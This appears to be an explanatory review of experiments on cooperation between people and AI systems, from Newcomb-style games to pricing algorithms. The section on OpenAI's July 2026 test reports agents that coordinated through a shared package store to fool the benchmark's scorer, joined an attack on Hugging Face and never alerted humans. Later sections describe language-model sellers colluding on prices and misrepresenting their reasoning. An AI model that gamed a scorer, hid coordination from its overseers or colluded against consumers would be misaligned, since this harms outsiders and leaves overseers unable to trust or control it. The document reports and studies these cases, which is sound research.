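The AI had no payoff in this task, so the effect must come from what people believed or how they reasoned, not from concern for the AI. In the second study, people who faced the AI thought on average that it would match their choice about 62% of the time. Even under EDT, that is too low to justify giving up the dollar, because the break-even accuracy is two thirds. At 62%, the expected value is $1.86 for taking only box B and $2.14 for taking both.

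People who took one box also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both boxes did. Naito and Shirado infer that the two groups differed in whether they treated their choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted. Using a statistical model, they estimate an 83% probability that mentioning an AI made this reasoning more common, which they acknowledge is not decisive.

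Some of the one-boxers seem to have been confused. A few explained that they took only box B because they expected the AI to predict that they would take both. If it had, box B would have been empty and they would have earned nothing. In the control groups, where the device was random, 15% to 26% also took only box B, although neither CDT nor EDT gives any reason to do so. The share of people who reasoned evidentially about the AI is therefore probably well below 40%.

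The effect also appears when a human makes the prediction. In a third study, 303 people read about hypothetical choices, such as whether to decline a job interview when another company makes offers only to candidates it predicts will decline. About 27% chose the equivalent of one box when an AI made the prediction, 37% when a human expert did, and 11% when there was no prediction.

In the fourth study, 201 people made the original choice five times and saw the result after each round. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only box B got nothing. The share of this group who took only box B fell over the five rounds, to 31% in the last. That is still twice the share in the second study's control groups, though people there chose only once.

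For the others, the prediction was always one box. They could have earned an extra dollar in every round by taking both, but the share who took one box stayed about the same. Someone who took one box every time always saw a correct prediction, so they saw no sign that taking both would have paid more. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because people's choices shifted towards its predictions, which never changed.

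### Expecting less of a machine, or caring less about it

People might cooperate less with a machine player because they expect it to defect, or because they care less about its payoff. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations by asking people to predict their partner's move as well as choose their own. About a thousand people each played one of four games once, with either a person or an AI. The researchers told them that the AI was being developed to reason as humans do, and its moves copied those of human players.

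The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 100, 70, 30 and 0 points, with each point worth 2 cents. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could either share, which gave them 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player nothing.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
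|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| **Trust, second player** | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| **Stag hunt** | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human. They also cooperated about as often with the AI as with a human when cooperating was in their own interest, as it is in the stag hunt and for a first player who trusts the partner to share. They cooperated less with the AI when they could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner.

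The clearest evidence comes from the second player in the trust game, who already knew that the partner had cooperated, so neither expectations nor evidential reasoning could affect the choice. A player who values each of the partner's points at a fraction w of her own should share when 70 + 70w is more than 100, which means w is above 3/7. Three quarters of the players acted as if they valued a human's points at least that much, but only a third did so for an AI's.

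The prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret. Among players who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI, which again suggests less concern for the AI. But nobody asked these players how their prediction would change if they made the other choice. A player who thinks people resemble her more than machines do would have a stronger evidential reason to cooperate with a person. The 7-point difference in expectations was not statistically significant, but with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

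Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which the partner could take a risk to help the player, with no possible benefit to the partner. The player then chose whether to return the favour. Of those who faced a human, 43% did so, compared with 22% of those who faced an AI. People who exploited the AI reported feeling less guilty than those who exploited a human.

### Who receives the machine's payoff

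People respond to whether another person receives what a machine earns. If no one does, caring less about the machine's points may be reasonable, since a machine has no use for money. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, compared different ways of handling the machine's payoff in an online experiment with 1,198 people. One of their games was the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the partner does nothing, so expectations about the partner's behaviour can't matter. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the project reports that people were willing to share almost twice as much when someone else received the machine's earnings as when they had no information about where the money went.

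Von Schenk and colleagues also reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that they treat the machine's payoff in very different ways. Cooperation rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. In a follow-up by Karpus and colleagues, some players learned that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and players still exploited it in the trust game. People may sympathize less with an institution than with a particular person. They might therefore be more generous than these results suggest toward an AI agent that they know is negotiating for a named user.

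Incentives can encourage cooperation even where concern is weak. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) found that rewards and punishments help people overcome their bias against partners they assume to be machines.

### Preferences about losses

People and AI agents may also value their own payoffs differently. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated games between "humans" who weigh losses more heavily than gains and AI agents that maximise expected utility. They tested no human subjects, so the results show only what would happen if people had such preferences.

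The trust game from Karpus and colleagues shows how loss aversion can affect the decision to trust. A first player who wants the highest average number of points should trust a partner who is more than 43% likely to share. If she instead compares each outcome with the 30 points she could keep, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain (a typical estimate in this literature), then trusting offers either a gain of 40 or a loss of 30 that counts as 67.5. The partner then has to be more than 63% likely to share.

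Loss aversion alone would not change the choice in a single prisoner's dilemma if the partner's move doesn't depend on the player's, because defection is still dominant.

### What people expect of language models

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, studied what people expect of their opponents in a contest that isn't a social dilemma. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If all three reason as far as possible and expect the others to do the same, they all choose zero. The prize is fixed and every player wants to win it, so choices mostly reflect these expectations.

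The 72 students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The number who chose zero rose from 3 to 11. When asked why, 6 of the 11 said the models could reason their way to zero, and 4 said they expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and splitting the prize.

They were wrong about the models. ChatGPT and Claude, in versions that are now very old, both chose 50. The mistake didn't hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. Practice may explain part of the change, since the students always played against people first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session that began with the human version of this contest, the difference between the averages shrank to 4 points and was no longer significant.

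### Repeated games with a chatbot

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 or another person. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Some participants could chat with their partner before choosing.

| Partner and chat | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
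|---|---|---|
| **AI, no chat** | 49% | 45% |
| **AI, chat before the first round** | 84% | 81% |
| **AI, chat before every round** | 85% | 83% |
| **Human, chat before every round** | about 77% | 69% |

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of its games, with or without chat, and mostly played tit-for-tat. With these payoffs, a participant who expects the partner either to reciprocate or to always defect does better by cooperating first if the chance of a reciprocator is above 27%. Yet without chat, an estimated 40% of participants always defected.

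Chat probably raised cooperation mainly by changing what people expected. They cooperated more from the first round, although the AI's opening moves hardly changed. But the experiment did not measure beliefs separately, and a sense of obligation may also have contributed, since people nearly always kept their promises to cooperate. They carried out their threats to punish defection only about half the time.

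People who could chat cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a human, whereas Karpus and colleagues' players exploited the AI. This difference makes sense if people care less about machines than about humans but expect similar behavior from both. A player who cooperates in a single prisoner's dilemma gives up some of their own payoff to benefit the AI. When the game is repeated and the partner reciprocates, cooperating also benefits the player, so caring less about the AI reduces cooperation less.

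The comparison between human and AI partners is imperfect, however, because the games between people took place at a different university from the games with AI chat, and their chats lasted 40 seconds instead of 120. The AI's 8-point advantage was also no longer statistically significant by the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos didn't have people play each other without chat, so their results don't show whether people would have trusted a silent human more than a silent AI.

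Even when people know exactly how a machine will play, they often don't choose what pays best. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told people that their opponent was a computer playing grim trigger. This removed uncertainty about the partner and any reason to care about its payoff. Only 1% to 3% of people always chose as the theory of rational choice predicts, and only 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time. Some people may therefore have defected against GPT-5.2 because they misjudged which choice paid best, not because of distrust or indifference.

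## Observations of AI agents in use

In a designed game, the researcher sets the payoffs and knows who is playing. To study agents working on ordinary tasks, the researcher has to reconstruct what each agent stood to gain. A test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 produced one detailed record of agents cooperating when nobody had asked them to. Pricing software has a longer history.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

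The i24NEWS report *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (November 2026) describes AI agents that gave up their own chance of completing a task to help others. The cases come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which studies the behaviour of AI models and worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible, and agents looking for a way around them found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there within five days. About 700 of them took part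 in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Most of the agents aimed to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some of the necessary experiments put an agent's own task at risk. In one kind, an agent left behind a script that would post a message to the board when the scorer read the agent's flag. The agent would no longer be running by then, so it couldn't benefit from the message, and a faulty script might spoil its submission. In another kind, an agent took down its own target program to see whether a modified, easier copy would replace it. If no such copy appeared, the agent was almost certain to fail.

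One agent, which still had a very large budget, worried that stopping early would forfeit its chance. Others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A second agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours, but gave in when another agent said the result would save hundreds of agents. METR could not confirm that the second agent went through with the plan. A third agent agreed to a test that might crash it and did not post again.

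Not every agent accepted the risk. The agent that invented the reporting script estimated a more than 10% chance of ruining its own submission, decided the result would add too little to what the others already knew, and deleted its script minutes before submitting.

METR reports "a number of cases" in which such experiments ended an agent's run, but gives no total. The agents on the message board were also far from typical. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release. METR relied on another OpenAI model to read most of the transcripts because they were so long, and found that this model made mistakes.

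### What the agents thought they were giving up

Many of the agents believed they had already failed. They had worked out how to generate the flags without using the specified weakness, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had done so. They called an agent that had seen its flag this way "poisoned".

Suppose an agent thinks it has a probability v of passing if it protects its own run, and that an experiment would end that run but raise the chances of n other agents by b each. If it values another agent's success at a fraction w of its own, it should volunteer when

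w · n · b > v

If the experiment would raise the chances of 300 agents by one percentage point each, n · b is 3. An agent with a 60% chance of passing should then volunteer only if w is above 0.2, and a poisoned agent that puts its chance at 5% should volunteer only if w is above about 0.02. So volunteering in these cases doesn't require much concern for others, provided the agent believes what the recruiters tell it about the benefits.

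METR understands that OpenAI never implemented the check the agents feared, and that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. Under the test's actual rules, a poisoned agent that wrecked its run gave up a success it could have had, but it believed it was giving up almost nothing. Anyone who knew only the rules and the agents' actions would greatly overestimate the agents' generosity.

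### Why they might have done it

Reciprocity explains these cases poorly. In a repeated game, cooperation benefits an agent only if it is likely enough to meet its partners again, but the recruiters looked for agents that were about to run out of budget. METR found a few explicit trades, such as one agent offering to guard another's modified target program if the other did the same, but these were a very small share of the messages.

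Since most of the agents were copies of one model, each might have taken its own choice as evidence of what the others would do. But an agent that cares only about its own task can't benefit from its copies' help once that task has failed, so evidential decision theory recommends refusing, as causal decision theory does.

An updateless agent could reach a different answer. Suppose 100 copies each have a 30% chance of passing, and one can volunteer to fail for certain, which would raise the other 99 copies' chances to 40% each. Before anyone knows who will be asked, a rule that whoever is asked must volunteer raises each copy's chance from 30% to 39.6%. An agent that follows the best rule would therefore volunteer, even out of pure self-interest. The reasoning METR quotes shows little sign of this argument and instead mentions peers, fairness, the collective and promises.

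Those words could express a goal that the agents shared. METR had a model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face. The model tagged 21 agents with helping peers or returning favours and 97 with wanting access to the scorer or information about it. An agent could have several reasons, and joining the attack didn't require it to sacrifice its own run.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how five released models treated other models in seven settings. The models' behaviour was often consistent with concern for each other's welfare, and Claude Opus 4.8 helped more when it had to give up less to do so, as the formula with w predicts. But Cassel and colleagues say that they can't easily show that concern caused the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether concern drove the cooperation in July.

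The agents may instead have been following instructions. METR notes that they may have taken requests on the message board as orders, and several of the sacrifices followed direct pressure from a recruiter. Instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some of the first agents to leave reporting scripts seem to have done so without being recruited.

In an analysis of the incident reported by i24NEWS, the sociologist Or Rubin suggests three possible sources for the behaviour: a trained tendency to be agreeable, the many examples of solidarity in human writing, and training that rewards a group for its joint result. OpenAI has evidence for something close to the third. It trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. In rare cases they used such channels during training, and training then reinforced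 the habit. This is a better explanation of why the agents talked to each other than of why some gave up their runs. Grading agents on their combined score would reinforce sacrifice too, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

A researcher could tell these explanations apart by rerunning the same situations without recruiters, or by telling the agents that their own tasks were still winnable. METR could not run these tests on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access after the incident. It is therefore unknown what the agents would otherwise have done.

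### How a pricing algorithm can learn a threat

Sellers that reset their prices every day play a repeated game. Suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 2 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and charging the high price is the cooperative move.

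Grim trigger would keep prices high, but a short price war can be enough. Suppose that after any undercutting, both sellers charge the low price for k rounds and then return to the high one. Undercutting gains 1 now and loses 1 in each round of the price war, so it doesn't pay if δ + δ² + … + δᵏ is at least 1:

| Length of the price war | High prices hold if δ is at least |
|---|---|
| **1 round** | never, for δ below 1 |
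| **2 rounds** | 0.62 |
| **3 rounds** | 0.54 |
| **Forever** | 0.50 |

For a seller that changes its price daily, tomorrow's profit is worth almost as much as today's, so a two-day price war is a sufficient threat.

Nobody has to program this threat. Many of the early studies used Q-learning, in which an algorithm estimates the long-run value of each price given what happened in the last round. After each round it updates its estimate:

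new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The number λ sets how quickly the algorithm learns. The algorithm usually chooses the price with the highest estimated value but sometimes tries another at random. If the discount factor δ is 0.95 and the rival never reacts, undercutting in every round is worth 60 and charging the high price is worth 40, so the algorithm learns to undercut. If the rival responds with a two-round price war, undercutting once is worth only about 39.1. The algorithm then learns to keep its price high, and its own reactions can teach the rival to do the same.

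### Collusion or just high prices?

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines autonomous algorithmic collusion as prices above the competitive level that algorithms produce without being designed to collude. This definition rests on the outcome, so meeting it doesn't by itself show that a threat is keeping prices up. Prices can also be high because costs are high, competitors are few, or the algorithms have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more.

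In a simulation, researchers can test directly for the threat of retaliation, as Calvano and colleagues did in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their Q-learning sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. Sellers that had merely failed to find the competitive price would not be expected to react this way. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of such collusion depends on the timing of the sellers' moves and on what they can observe.

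Researchers can't make every business in a real market cut its prices, so field studies have to rely on comparisons. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how those stations set prices. Profit margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. Higher costs or better demand forecasts should also have affected stations without competitors, so the pattern is fairly good evidence that the software weakened competition.

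It is weaker evidence of a learned threat, because the researchers could not see the algorithms. Brown and MacKay showed in theory that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium, for example when one firm can respond faster than another. Researchers also can't tell from price records what each seller expected to happen after a price cut that neither made.

### Language models as sellers

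Q-learning sellers usually need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models avoid much of this because they can start setting prices from a written instruction. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that sellers run by language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed those prices. The study also examined how the sellers would respond in situations that hadn't arisen, and found that concerns about a price war helped keep prices high.

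An AI seller's written reasoning is not a reliable test for collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models in markets with two or three sellers, using the Nash equilibrium price as the competitive benchmark. The most collusive model openly stated its intent to cooperate but misrepresented other parts of its reasoning. The model whose reasoning was most faithful in structure also kept prices above the benchmark.

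Sellers can collude by dividing a market instead of agreeing on a price. *Institutional AI* describes earlier simulations in which language-model firms with a memory of past rounds divided a market by specialising in different products, without communicating directly. Firms can also specialise for ordinary business reasons, so the division alone would not prove collusion.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical sellers, whereas real firms use different models, instructions and data. Theory suggests that some of these differences matter. For example, a seller that values the future too little to be deterred by the threat of retaliation will undercut the others, however patient they are.

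### Test marketplaces

Shopping agents could make markets more competitive by comparing more offers than a person would. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) simulated a market, with no real customers or purchases, in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented competing businesses. The leading models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool was ideal, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

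This matters for cooperation because a business has a reason to offer good quality only if customers respond to it. If a shopping agent is almost as likely to buy when quality is poor, p_C − p_D is close to zero and the business does better by cutting costs. *Institutional AI* also reports work from 2026 in which platforms and sellers, with no agreement between them, separately learned strategies that together exploited shopping agents' biases, and consumers lost out.

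### Harm to people outside the game

Most measures of cooperation count only the players' payoffs. CoopEval, for instance, would score two colluding sellers as a success. Suppose the buyers in the pricing example gain 5 when both prices are low and 2 when both are high. Collusion then raises the sellers' total from 2 to 4 but lowers the combined total for sellers and buyers from 7 to 6.

The agents in OpenAI's test also cooperated at other people's expense. They broke into Hugging Face's systems, and their norms did little to protect outsiders. One agent asked the message board whether it could use a hacked account to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none that actually did. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to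 Cooperate* (2026) makes the related point that, among people, the sanctions that sustain cooperation can also sustain harmful norms.

The same mechanisms also support useful work. Agents need to share information and divide tasks to handle large projects, and OpenAI says that communication between them is not inherently a problem. Hugging Face itself hosts spaces where people's agents coordinate through a shared message board, and its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised" by what the agents had done. Reciprocity can help sustain high prices, but it can also give suppliers a reason to be honest.

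Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people generally want firms to compete on price, and that some approaches to AI safety depend on AI systems competing with each other. But agents can also harm outsiders without cooperating. In the 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% in a very short time, and algorithmic high-frequency traders played a major role.
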